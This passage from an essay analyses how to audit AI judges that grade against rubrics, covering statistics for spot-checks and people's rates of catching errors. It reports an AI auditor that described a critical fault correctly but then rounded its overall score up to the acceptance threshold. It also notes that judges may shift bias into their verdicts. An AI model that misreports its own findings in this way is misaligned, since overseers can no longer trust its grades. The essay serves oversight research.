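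Four newer judges chose a side on 21% to 48% of these mixed claims, although their instructions defined the "conflicting" verdict in detail and included three examples of it. When required to list the evidence on both sides first, GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 of the mixed claims, and in 18 of those cases its own list contained evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33, and its list contained opposing evidence in 23 of them. These lists typically contained two items of opposing evidence.

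When asked directly, the judges often recognised conflicting evidence in cases where their first verdict had chosen a side. In a fresh conversation, each judge was asked whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, without being asked for a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45, each time quoting a passage for both directions. An inability to recognise the conflict therefore doesn't fully explain the first verdicts, but these results don't show that the judges had considered it when reaching them.

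Listing the evidence first reduced these errors for GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b, but not for Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of choosing a side fell from 29% to 18%, a drop of 17 verdicts. But it also labelled 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting, so much of the improvement came from using that label more freely. gpt-oss-120b gave 14 fewer unauthorised verdicts without an increase in false conflicts.

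The judge may have been right to override some of the evidence, since it can list a weak objection and reasonably reject it. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. When two reviewers independently checked 20 claims, one thought that three should remain "conflicting" and the other thought that two different claims should. A reviewer who sees evidence on both sides therefore also needs to know how much contrary evidence the criterion allows.

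### From findings to the score

A judge can also reach sound verdicts and then give a score that does not follow from them. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose publishing research as linked files of claims, code and evidence. They built an AI auditor to review research in this format and planted five errors in each of 23 research packages. One error was a claim recommending an approach that the package's records described as a dead end.

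The auditor found that error in all 23 packages and flagged it as critical in 22. But the score for the relevant dimension did not drop to the level the rubric prescribed. In 17 packages, the auditor also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. An author who read only the decision would have missed a serious fault that the auditor had described correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models should produce findings, and that code should calculate the verdict from them.

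Sometimes the rubric has no rule for the judge to break. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an example with two answers to a question about how to get to a university campus. Answer A describes walking and taking the bus, and Answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria but does not specify how much each matters.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weights 1 | Weights 2 |
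|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first set of weights, and B wins by the same margin with the second. Every criterion-level verdict is correct in both cases, and a reviewer who checked all eight would still not know which answer should win.

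Pan and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $x$ be the list of differences between the two answers, here $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric permits. The possible gap between the totals runs from

$$\min_{w \in W} w^\top x \quad \text{to} \quad \max_{w \in W} w^\top x$$

The rubric supports a winner only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. In the example, the range runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so picking a winner requires an extra assumption about what matters more.

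A judge can make that assumption without stating it. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of answers with conflicting strengths, each in both orders. With no rule for trade-offs, the model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 comparisons and stated no assumption in 119 of them. When the prompt specified that a winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none, the model never picked a winner. The answer format also changed, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Still, a current model can evidently follow such a rule when the criteria are clear-cut.

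In less capable setups, six open-weight judges that answered without reasoning picked unsupported winners in 9% to 81% of conflicts, even though they had the correct criterion results and a rule that banned deciding by majority. Whenever one of them chose the same answer in both orders, it chose the one that won on more criteria.

A rubric with fixed weights, like the one for the feverish baby, makes its trade-offs explicit in advance. When a rubric has no weights, or when a judge reads the whole rubric and returns its own overall rating, an itemised report can include every verdict and still omit the weighting assumption that decided the grade.

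### Computing the total in code

If code calculates the total, the judge cannot round it up to a threshold or forget a prescribed penalty. Anyone with the verdicts and the formula can reproduce the result. Writing the code also forces the rubric's author to settle details that prose can leave vague. For example, a weighted sum can't express that one dangerous error fails the whole reply, so the author would have to add a separate instruction, such as a cap of 0.40 on any reply that gives a dose without asking the baby's weight. With correct verdicts, the fever reply would then score 0.40 instead of 0.56.

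But code can't correct the verdicts it receives. From the judge's original verdicts on the fever reply, a program would still calculate 8/9.

Pan and colleagues found the same limit with real preferences. They selected 23 pairs of answers where four people agreed about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and where these criteria favoured different answers. Under the explicit rule, no judge should have picked a winner, but GPT-6.1-sol did so in 16 of 45 valid comparisons. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own assessment of the criteria, which differed from the people's. Code that applied the rule to the model's assessments would therefore have picked the same 16 winners.

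A further experiment removed the AI judge. The researchers used a program to apply the rule to people's ratings of individual criteria and compared the result with each person's overall preference. The program picked the wrong answer in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used the person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of three other people. The rule and the comparisons were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the ratings.

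Declaring a trade-off lets a program decide more cases, but the added verdicts match people's preferences less often. In another collection of human ratings, Pan and colleagues allowed each of four criteria a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, which let the program decide some conflicts, where each answer was better on at least one criterion. Its verdicts differed from people's overall preference in 3.9% of these newly decided cases, compared with 0.9% of the cases in which one answer was at least as good on every criterion. A developer can therefore let the program decide the clear cases and send the conflicts to a person.

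Moving the sum into code could also move the bias into the verdicts. An auditor that can no longer round its average up to a threshold might instead mark a doubtful criterion as met. None of these experiments tested for this. A developer could guard against it by keeping the weights and the pass mark out of the judge's prompt, since the judge does not need them to decide whether a reply mentions a dose.

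### Whether correct verdicts are enough

One objection is that an audit only needs to establish whether the verdicts are correct. On that view, if the reply to the parent does give a dose, it does not matter whether the judge noticed "2.5 ml" or guessed. People's reasons can be unreliable too. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which human judges decided a criminal appeal. Three reversed the conviction although their written reasoning pointed to upholding it. The experimenters had varied how sympathetic the defendant was, but none of the explanations mentioned sympathy, whether they came from the judges or from the law students and GPT given the same task.

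The reply is right when someone checks every verdict that matters against the work itself, as a student does when disputing a single criterion. It is weaker in three other situations.

Many criteria have borderline cases in which either verdict is defensible. Suppose a judge grades 200 long essays and 200 short ones on whether the argument is well developed. In each group, 70 clearly meet the criterion, 70 clearly do not, and 60 could go either way. If the judge passes every borderline long essay and fails every borderline short one, 65% of the long essays pass but only 35% of the short ones do. A reviewer who overturns only indefensible verdicts will let all 400 stand, even though the judge decided 120 of them by length.

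The cause of a verdict also matters when nobody checks the remaining verdicts. A judge that rewards length may be right most of the time if better answers tend to be longer. Once students or AI models learn to pad their work, the judge will be wrong much more often, and its earlier record will be a poor guide to its accuracy. This is a particular danger in training, which rewards a model for whatever the judge favours.

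Finally, developers use rationales to decide what to fix. If a speech judge's rationale cites a recording's clarity as a strength when the verdict actually depended on volume, a developer who believes the rationale will try to improve the wrong feature. This can happen even when the verdict is correct.

To find these problems, a developer has to test the judge as well as check its verdicts. Names, dates and other labels are easy to remove from the prompt, but length is part of the work. To test its effect, the developer can add redundant sentences to a sample of outputs, grade both versions and count how many verdicts change. If verdicts shift consistently on a criterion that the extra sentences do not affect, the judge is being influenced by something that may not appear in its rationales.

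## What a spot-check costs and what it can show

Checking a verdict should take less work than grading the output again, because the evidence quote shows the reviewer where to look. Suppose a thirty-page report takes an hour to read and another minute to grade on each of 20 criteria, or 80 minutes in total. Confirming one "met" verdict with a good quote might take two minutes, one to read around the passage and one to compare it with the criterion.

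Quotes save no time on verdicts that something is absent or on criteria about the whole text, because the reviewer has to spend an hour reading all of it to check them. After that, every other verdict takes about a minute to check with or without a quote, so checking the full itemised report takes 80 minutes, the same as regrading the text. Quotes also save little time when the output is short.

A spot-check saves the most work on long outputs, but only if the evidence is in one place. A criterion about citation format can require checking the citations in every section, and one about an agent's tool use can require checking every tool call.

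### Measured times

Few studies have timed reviewers with and without AI verdicts. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes the most useful one, a randomised trial in an economics course with 354 students at the University of Michigan. Eleven teaching assistants graded one assignment with an AI tool and another with the same software without the AI. For each criterion, the tool highlighted relevant sentences, gave a verdict and suggested feedback. It used the older GPT-4o, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched an expert's verdicts on essays from the same course only about one percentage point more often.

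In the trial, grading took about as long with the AI as without it. This doesn't show how long checking took, because the assistants also wrote more feedback with the AI, an average of 286 words per essay compared with 157. Interviews suggest the AI also saved little time because the assistants judged each criterion themselves before checking its verdict. They overturned 11.3% of the AI's verdicts.

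Grading these essays by hand was also quick. The expert produced 2,100 verdicts from scratch in a little over 13 hours, or about 22 seconds each, so a quote could save only seconds per verdict. Labelling the research reports and coding transcripts for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* took far longer, about 500 person-hours including time spent rechecking disagreements, or roughly six minutes per label. The coding transcripts had up to 180 turns. Quotes could save the most time on long outputs like these, but the study did not time reviewers who started from a judge's quotes.

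Larger claimed savings tend to leave out the checking. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pensieve Grader*, report that their company's software cuts grading time by an average of 65%. They did not time instructors checking its grades, but estimated the time as

$$t_{\text{with AI}} = t_{\text{avg}}(IJ - c)$$

where $t_{\text{avg}}$ is the average time to grade one answer, $I$ the number of students, $J$ the number of questions, and $c$ the number of answers that the software graded correctly and with high confidence. The formula assumes that the instructor spends no time on those $c$ answers. But an instructor can't tell which high-confidence grades are correct without checking them. These grades were 95.4% accurate, so with 1,000 answers, a 65% saving implies about 681 high-confidence grades, of which 31 are wrong. The formula charges the instructor for regrading exactly those 31. A random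 check of 31 high-confidence grades would find one or two of them.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* compared a model with manual assessment in duplicate. The model assessed 33 papers on 22 criteria in about 3 hours 40 minutes, while the manual assessment took about 40 hours. The model's average accuracy was 91.9%, so about 59 of its 726 verdicts were wrong. The model's time doesn't include the time a person would need to find those errors.

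### What a clean sample shows

Checking a sample avoids most of the work. Suppose a judge gets a share $p$ of its verdicts wrong, the errors are independent, and a reviewer checks $n$ verdicts chosen at random. The chance that all of them are right is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

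If a reviewer checks 60 verdicts and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors. The bound depends on how many verdicts the reviewer checks and hardly at all on their share of the total, so 60 checks give about the same bound for 3,000 verdicts as for 3 million. If 3 of the 60 verdicts are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%.

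The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every wrong verdict in the sample, but experts in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) caught only 44% of planted errors. With a catch rate $s$, the bound becomes $3/(ns)$, so 60 clean checks at 44% put the error rate below about 11%. Lowering the bound to 5% again takes about 136 clean checks.

The same experts flagged about 10% of correct grades as wrong. At that false-alarm rate, 60 correct verdicts would produce six flags on average, and none at all only 0.2% of the time. A spotless report from such reviewers would be a reason to ask whether they had checked anything. When the catch rate $s$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ are known, the share of verdicts flagged, $a$, gives an estimate of the error rate:

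$$\hat p = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

If reviewers flag 13% of a large sample, the estimated error rate is 0.03/0.34, or about 9%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 12% instead of 10%, the same flags would imply an error rate of 3%.

A second person who checks each flag can remove many false alarms but won't catch errors that nobody flagged. The second person may also disagree with the first. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers graded 171 answers with the same criterion-based rubric and gave exactly the same score on only about 45% of them. Yes-or-no verdicts leave less room for disagreement than scores do, but a reviewer's objection still doesn't prove that the judge was wrong.

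Reviewers may also defer to a verdict they can see. For *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, two experts saw the judge's scores and explanations while marking a random 20% of its results as valid or invalid. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which used an AI pipeline to find regulated personal data in published prediction models, audited 1,000 of 19,405 publications and hid the AI's labels and reasons from the reviewer. Based on the audit, it multiplied a key count from the pipeline by 0.415. A blind audit may take longer because the reviewer can't use the judge's quotes, but it prevents the judge's labels from influencing the reviewer's.

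### Errors that cluster

Errors in one report are rarely independent. A judge that loses track of a long transcript may get several of its criteria wrong, and a good first impression can spread from one verdict to the next. Statisticians measure this with the intra-report correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if an error in one verdict says nothing about the other verdicts in the same report, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. When a sample contains $m$ verdicts from each report, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated error rate by the design effect:

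$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 verdicts per report and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. A sample of 300 verdicts from 15 reports is then equivalent to about 63 independent ones. If all 300 are right, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 5%, rather than the 1% given by the simple formula.

Two real audits show how much it matters how a sample's verdicts are spread across responses. Xie and colleagues took six verdicts from each of 100 responses. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 verdicts from only 12 reports. The correlation between verdicts from the same response or report is unknown in both audits, so the table assumes 0.2 for each.

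| Sample | Outputs | Verdicts per output | Total verdicts | Design effect | Equivalent independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 15 | 20 | 300 | 4.8 | 63 |
| Xie and colleagues | 100 | 6 | 600 | 2.0 | 300 |
| *DRBench Pro* | 12 | about 308 | 3,695 | 62 | 59 |

Under this assumption, the largest sample gives the least information about the judge's overall error rate. At a correlation of 0.2, twelve reports are equivalent to at most 12/0.2 = 60 independent verdicts, however many criteria each report has. At a correlation of 0.05, the 3,695 verdicts would be equivalent to about 226 independent ones.

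Statistically, then, it is best to take one verdict from each of many reports. But if the reviewer has to read each report in full, it is wasteful to read for an hour and check one criterion. If reading a report costs $C$ minutes and each verdict costs another $c$, the most efficient number per report is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If a report takes an hour to read, each verdict takes a minute to check and the correlation is 0.2, this gives about 15 verdicts per report. If the quotes are enough to check the verdicts and starting on a new report takes only two minutes, it gives about 3. Good quotes therefore make each check quicker and let the reviewer cover more reports in the same time.

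Errors can cluster by criterion too. Suppose a judge grades every essay in a class on the same 20 criteria and always misreads one of them. A random sample of 20 verdicts has only a 64% chance of including that criterion, while a sample of 20 with one verdict from each criterion is certain to include it.

### Estimating an error rate and correcting a grade

An error rate from a spot-check helps a developer decide whether to use a judge, but it does little for a student or a model given a wrong grade. If 5% of a judge's 3,000 verdicts are wrong, a random check of 60 will include about 3 of the 150 errors, and correcting those leaves about 147 in place.

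Random checks of a single report are weak as well. Suppose 2 of its 20 verdicts are wrong and a reviewer checks 4 at random. The chance that the four include at least one wrong verdict is

$$1 - \binom{18}{4}\Big/\binom{20}{4} = 1 - \frac{3060}{4845} \approx 37\%$$

A reviewer who catches 44% of the wrong verdicts they check has only about a 17% chance of flagging at least one in the spot-check. Even if the same reviewer checked all 20 verdicts, the chance of flagging at least one of the two errors would be 69%, and the chance of flagging both would be 19%.

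*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so a developer cannot generally assume that rates measured on one agent hold for another. It recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities and tracking the result with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the auditor checks it. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if the auditor keeps checking until the result looks good. The protocol has not yet been tested on real agents with live AI judges.

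### Targeted checking

A reviewer who wants to correct grades can do better by choosing which verdicts to check, most directly those that could change the decision. In the judge's report on the feverish baby, the reply earned 8 of 9 points. If the pass mark is 0.75, or 6.75 points, the reply can lose 1.25 points and still pass. Withdrawing the plain-language point would remove only 1, and correcting the verdict on feeding could only raise the total. Only the verdicts on same-day care (5 points), the fever threshold (2) and the dose (3) could each make the reply fail. If all three are right, the reply passes even if the other two are wrong. Here the dose verdict is wrong, and correcting it makes the reply fail.

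This method works best when a few criteria account for most of the points. Suppose instead that 20 criteria are worth a point each, the pass mark is 13 and the judge awards 15. Three false "met" verdicts would turn a fail into a pass, so the reviewer has to confirm 13 of the 15 "met" verdicts to be sure of the pass.

Another common choice is to check the verdicts in which the judge is least confident. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), a study that included olympiad scripts, found confidence useful for setting the order of review, although some high-confidence grades differed from the official marks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* takes one right and one wrong verdict at random and measures how often Jev, one of its two classifiers, is more confident in the right one. Chance would give 50%. The figure was 57% to 70% on six sets of outputs with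 graded scales, and 49% on English learners' essays. Checking low-confidence verdicts first therefore finds errors somewhat faster on most material, but it leaves confident errors unchecked, and other judges mostly repeat those.

Checking whether a judge's verdicts change between runs is easy, but it often flags few of them. In the tests by Tkachenko and colleagues, this check would flag only about 3% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts, far fewer than the experts disputed.

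### Comparing similar answers

A reviewer can also look for similar answers that received different grades. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, set out a procedure for this in July 2026. It takes all the graded answers to one exam question and runs as follows:

1. Divide the answers at random into groups of a fixed maximum size.
2. Have an AI model compare the answers, scores, rationales and rubric criteria within each group.
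3. Flag scores that do not fit the rubric, similar reasoning with different marks, low confidence, unsupported feedback and incomplete results.
4. Shuffle the answers into new groups and repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. Merge duplicate flags and rank them by severity, effect on the score and confidence.

The instructor works down the ranked list and approves, revises or rejects each grade. The checklist for each flagged answer includes whether the score is within the rubric's point limits, whether similar answers received similar scores and whether the rationale cites the student's actual reasoning. It also covers technical faults, such as a file that failed to load.

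The regrouping matters because two similar answers can reveal an inconsistency only if they are in the same group. With 28 scripts, the number in Sapkota and Murshed's exam data, and groups of seven, a given pair has a 22% chance (6/27) of sharing a group in any one round. The chance that they share a group at least once is 72% after five rounds and 92% after ten. In a class of 300 with the same group size, it is only about 18% after ten rounds. For large classes, grouping answers by similarity would make more sense than grouping them at random.

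Sapkota and Murshed propose this audit but tested only the grading. Under strict instructions, the AI graders often withheld credit for partly correct reasoning. More lenient instructions reduced the average error in Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam totals from 12.66 points to 8.00. The audit could miss this type of error, because a judge that is equally harsh on everyone gives similar answers similar marks, and comparing them would not reveal the error. The comparing model might also share the grader's mistakes.

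### Reweighting a targeted sample

Targeted checks find more errors than random ones, so the share of errors they find is higher than the judge's true error rate. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 low-confidence verdicts, of which 30% are wrong, and 9,000 high-confidence verdicts, of which 4% are wrong. Its true error rate is (300 + 360)/10,000 = 6.6%. A reviewer checks 200 low-confidence and 100 high-confidence verdicts, chosen at random within each group, and finds 60 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. The raw share of errors is 64/300, or 21%, more than three times the true rate.

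*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the standard correction for audits of AI outputs, which is to weight each group's result by the group's share of the whole:

$$\hat p = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat p_j = 0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.04 = 6.6\%$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of verdicts in group $j$, $N$ the total, and $\hat p_j$ the error rate the reviewer found in that group. The estimate is valid because the verdicts to check are chosen at random within each group. The confidence scores only sort the verdicts into groups, so they don't have to be accurate.

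Each error found among the high-confidence verdicts has a large effect on the estimate. The reviewer checked one in five low-confidence verdicts, so each error found there counts as 5. The reviewer checked only one in 90 high-confidence verdicts, so each error found there counts as 90, and one more would raise the estimate by 0.9 percentage points. As a result, the targeted sample has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for 300 verdicts drawn at random from the whole set. However, the reviewer would have found only about 20 errors to correct in the random sample, instead of 64.

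If the reviewer had checked only low-confidence verdicts, no weighting could have recovered the overall error rate. Even with all of them checked, that rate could be anywhere from 3%, if every high-confidence verdict was right, to 93%, if every one was wrong. The same problem affects verdicts reviewed because a student complained or something looked odd, since nobody knows how likely each verdict was to be picked. A university that reviews only disputed verdicts therefore needs a separate random sample to learn how often its judge is wrong.

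## Whether people catch errors in itemised reports

How much a spot-check reveals depends heavily on the catch rate, the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers flag. An itemised report might raise that rate because it puts each verdict next to its evidence, but it might also lower the rate because a fluent rationale can lead reviewers to accept a wrong verdict.

Researchers could settle this with an experiment. They would collect outputs that an AI judge had graded partly wrong, then show one group of reviewers the itemised reports and a comparable group only the holistic scores. They would record how many errors the reviewers caught, how often they raised false alarms, and how long they took. Both groups would need a common measure of success, because only readers of the itemised report can flag a particular verdict. For the reply about the feverish baby, researchers could ask all reviewers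 for a corrected total and measure how far each answer is from 0.56.

No published study seems to have tested whether people catch errors in itemised reports from AI judges. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from people checking AI answers rather than AI grades.

### The nearest experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) varied how much of an AI fact-check people could see. The AI split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, gave a reason and a judgment for each claim, and then labelled the whole sentence accurate or inaccurate. Its full output resembles an itemised report with an overall grade. Crowd workers rated sentences with either one version of this output or no assistance, with about 72 people per version. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where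 its label was right 60.5% of the time.

When the AI was right, workers who saw the label, the judgments, the reasons and the quotes rated 86% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted workers. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted workers. Workers who saw only the overall label also did worse on those sentences, but the drop was not statistically significant. The best version, which showed only search results and quotes, raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without assistance).

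This is a warning about itemised reports, but it doesn't show that they are worse than a bare label. The test for over-reliance compared each version with no assistance, and one effect can be significant and another not even when they barely differ. The workers were also checking facts about the world, whereas a reviewer of an AI judge mostly compares a verdict with a text.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found a similar contrast between quotes and explanations in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). They asked people to check details that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants had either the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as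 people with the full article, but people with explanations missed more errors. The prompt had told the model to justify the answer, so most explanations of wrong answers supported them. An AI judge's rationale likewise supports its verdict when the verdict is wrong.

Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) found that participants rated the underlying documents the most useful source of information but used them less often when an explanation was available.

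### Planted errors in EduPanel

Dong and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how often experts notice an AI judge's errors. They tested EduPanel, their judge for teaching videos, which gives a score from 1 to 5 and a rationale on each of ten dimensions, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's 120 scores and rationales, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The experts were warned that the judge could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered some of its scores.

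Each altered score differed from the judge's original by at least two points. The researchers kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, which left 26 (9 scores that were too high and 17 that were too low). For comparison, they used 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the reference score.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the inflated scores and 40% of the deflated ones. Larger errors were easier to notice:

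| Size of the planted error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The catch rate for the judge's real errors is probably lower. Only 8% of its original scores were two or more points from the reference, so most of its real errors were smaller than any planted one. The screening also removed errors that require outside knowledge. If a planted score kept its original rationale, the mismatch would have been another clue.

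The experts had another advantage, since they had watched and scored each video before seeing the judge's opinion. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that reviewers who see an AI's decision first tend to anchor on it. Most reviewers would start from the itemised report to save time, so they might catch fewer errors than these experts did.

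The 44% figure, however, depends on which ratings count as flags. The experts' average agreement was 2.73 with planted errors and 3.85 with correct scores, so some of the misses were probably neutral ratings rather than approvals. When a planted error and a correct score were compared at random, the planted error received the lower agreement 77% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Counting neutral ratings as flags would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

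The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% where the judge's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problem without acting on it. But an expert who has already scored a video and then sees a wrong score from the judge has no reason to revise. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the planted score, about 11 of 312 ratings. The low revision rate is therefore mildly reassuring about these experts. It would be a problem in a system where the judge's grade stands unless somebody overturns it, because a wrong grade would remain if people doubted it but didn't say so.

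The judge's real scores may also have helped. On the 86 entries the researchers had not altered, the average error of the experts' own scores fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the judge's. The reference scores took the judge's comments into account, which favours this result. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' blind scores. No group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of the gain may come from rescoring itself.

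### What a flag is worth

Whether a catch rate of 44% is useful depends on how common errors are. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers perform as the EduPanel experts did. They would flag 22 of the 50 wrong verdicts and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so fewer than one in five flagged verdicts would actually be wrong. If a university reversed every flagged verdict, it would correct 22 errors but introduce 95 new ones, raising the number of wrong verdicts from 50 to 123.

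The same calculation gives a better result for less accurate judges. The last row uses the rate at which GPT-5 mini disagreed with experts on difficult professional tasks.

| Wrong verdicts per 1,000 | Wrong verdicts flagged | Correct verdicts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Wrong verdicts if every flag reverses a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 95 | 19% | 123 |
| 100 | 44 | 90 | 33% | 146 |
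| 275 | 121 | 73 | 63% | 227 |

If $p$ is the judge's error rate, $s$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then reversing every flagged verdict reduces errors only when

$$p > \frac{f}{s+f} = \frac{0.10}{0.54} \approx 19\%$$

Reviewers with these rates would therefore make a good judge worse if their objections were final. Requiring a similar reviewer to confirm each flag does not help much. If the two work independently, the second confirms about 10 of the 22 real catches and about 10 of the 95 false alarms, so the number of wrong verdicts stays at about 50.

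Flags are much more useful for choosing what an expert examines next. With 50 wrong verdicts, an expert who resolved all 117 flags correctly would fix 22 errors without rereading the other 883 verdicts. Those 883 would still contain 28 errors, an error rate of 3.2% instead of 5%.

These figures depend heavily on the false-alarm rate, and the EduPanel rate may be too high for clear yes-or-no criteria. EduPanel counted a score as correct if it was within a point of the reference, so some of the experts' objections to "correct" scores may have been fair. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, reviewers would flag 19 correct verdicts instead of 95, and just over half of their flags would be right.

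### Measuring whether a justification helps

A high catch rate may only mean that the errors were easy to see. To find out whether the judge's reasons helped, researchers need to know how well people would have done without them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this called error verifiability, the degree to which a justification helps readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

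Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ be 1 if a rater judges the answer correctly without the justification, and $c_j$ be 1 if a rater judges it correctly with the justification. The two values of $G$ and the two values of $c_0$ divide the answers into four cells. The measure is the average success rate across the cells, each with equal weight:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}}\;\sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \Pr(c_j = 1 \mid G = g,\; c_0 = b)$$

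As with balanced accuracy, the equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well by trusting a model that is usually right. A rater who accepts everything has a $v_{\text{bal}}$ of 0.5. Splitting the answers by $c_0$ also separates two effects that an average can hide, since a justification might help raters with answers they would otherwise have misjudged but mislead them on answers they would have judged correctly.

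EduPanel has no condition without rationales, so nobody can calculate $v_{\text{bal}}$ for it. A simpler average of the experts' success rates on wrong scores (44%) and correct scores (90%) is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for approving every score.

Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on answers to 40 competition-style maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justifications and eight with them. Accuracy was 0.836 without the justifications and 0.809 with them. With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is about four judgments, which is weak evidence that justifications reduce accuracy. The result does suggest that they gave little help to students who could already check the answers themselves.

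The other main finding is that more accurate models tended to give less checkable justifications. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that the most accurate ones usually ranked among the lowest on $v_{\text{bal}}$. The gap came mainly from wrong answers. Direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, appeared to contribute to it. The researchers tested a small open model, Tulu, on school maths problems and looked at wrong answers that raters had misjudged without a justification. With the justification, raters recognised 71.7% of these errors before this training stage and 60.2% afterwards. The researchers suggest that such training makes all reasoning more fluent, including the reasoning behind wrong answers.

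The raters in these comparisons were small AI models, not people, and their judgments agreed only moderately with the students' (kappa of about 0.5). A strong model also tends to fail on harder questions, where its errors would be hard to spot however it explained them. Dividing the answers into four cells only partly corrects for this.

Even if the finding holds for people and AI judges, a more accurate judge can still leave fewer uncaught errors. A judge that makes half as many errors leaves more of them uncaught only if reviewers become more than twice as likely to miss each one. In the Tulu example, the miss rate rose from 28.3% to 39.8%, a relative increase of about 40%.

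### Layouts and explanations that helped

Two experiments found that people could catch more errors when the reasoning was laid out better or came with an explanation. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive layouts that kept the problem beside the solution, coloured each quantity consistently and separated the steps. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the faulty step.

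Students using a diagram of linked steps, the best layout, located the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% with ordinary text. They were also about seven seconds faster per problem, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment hardly tested false alarms, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution would have been right 90% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the best group. Locating the faulty step is a better measure, because rejecting everything doesn't reveal where the error is. The statistical reporting is also doubtful, since the paper gives an identical test statistic for accuracy, error location and time. Still, the 19-point difference is large, and the layout resembles a good itemised report, which also breaks a judgement into parts and shows what each part relies on.

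Written explanations helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Some students saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw the AI's probability for each option, or an explanation written by the AI or a human expert.

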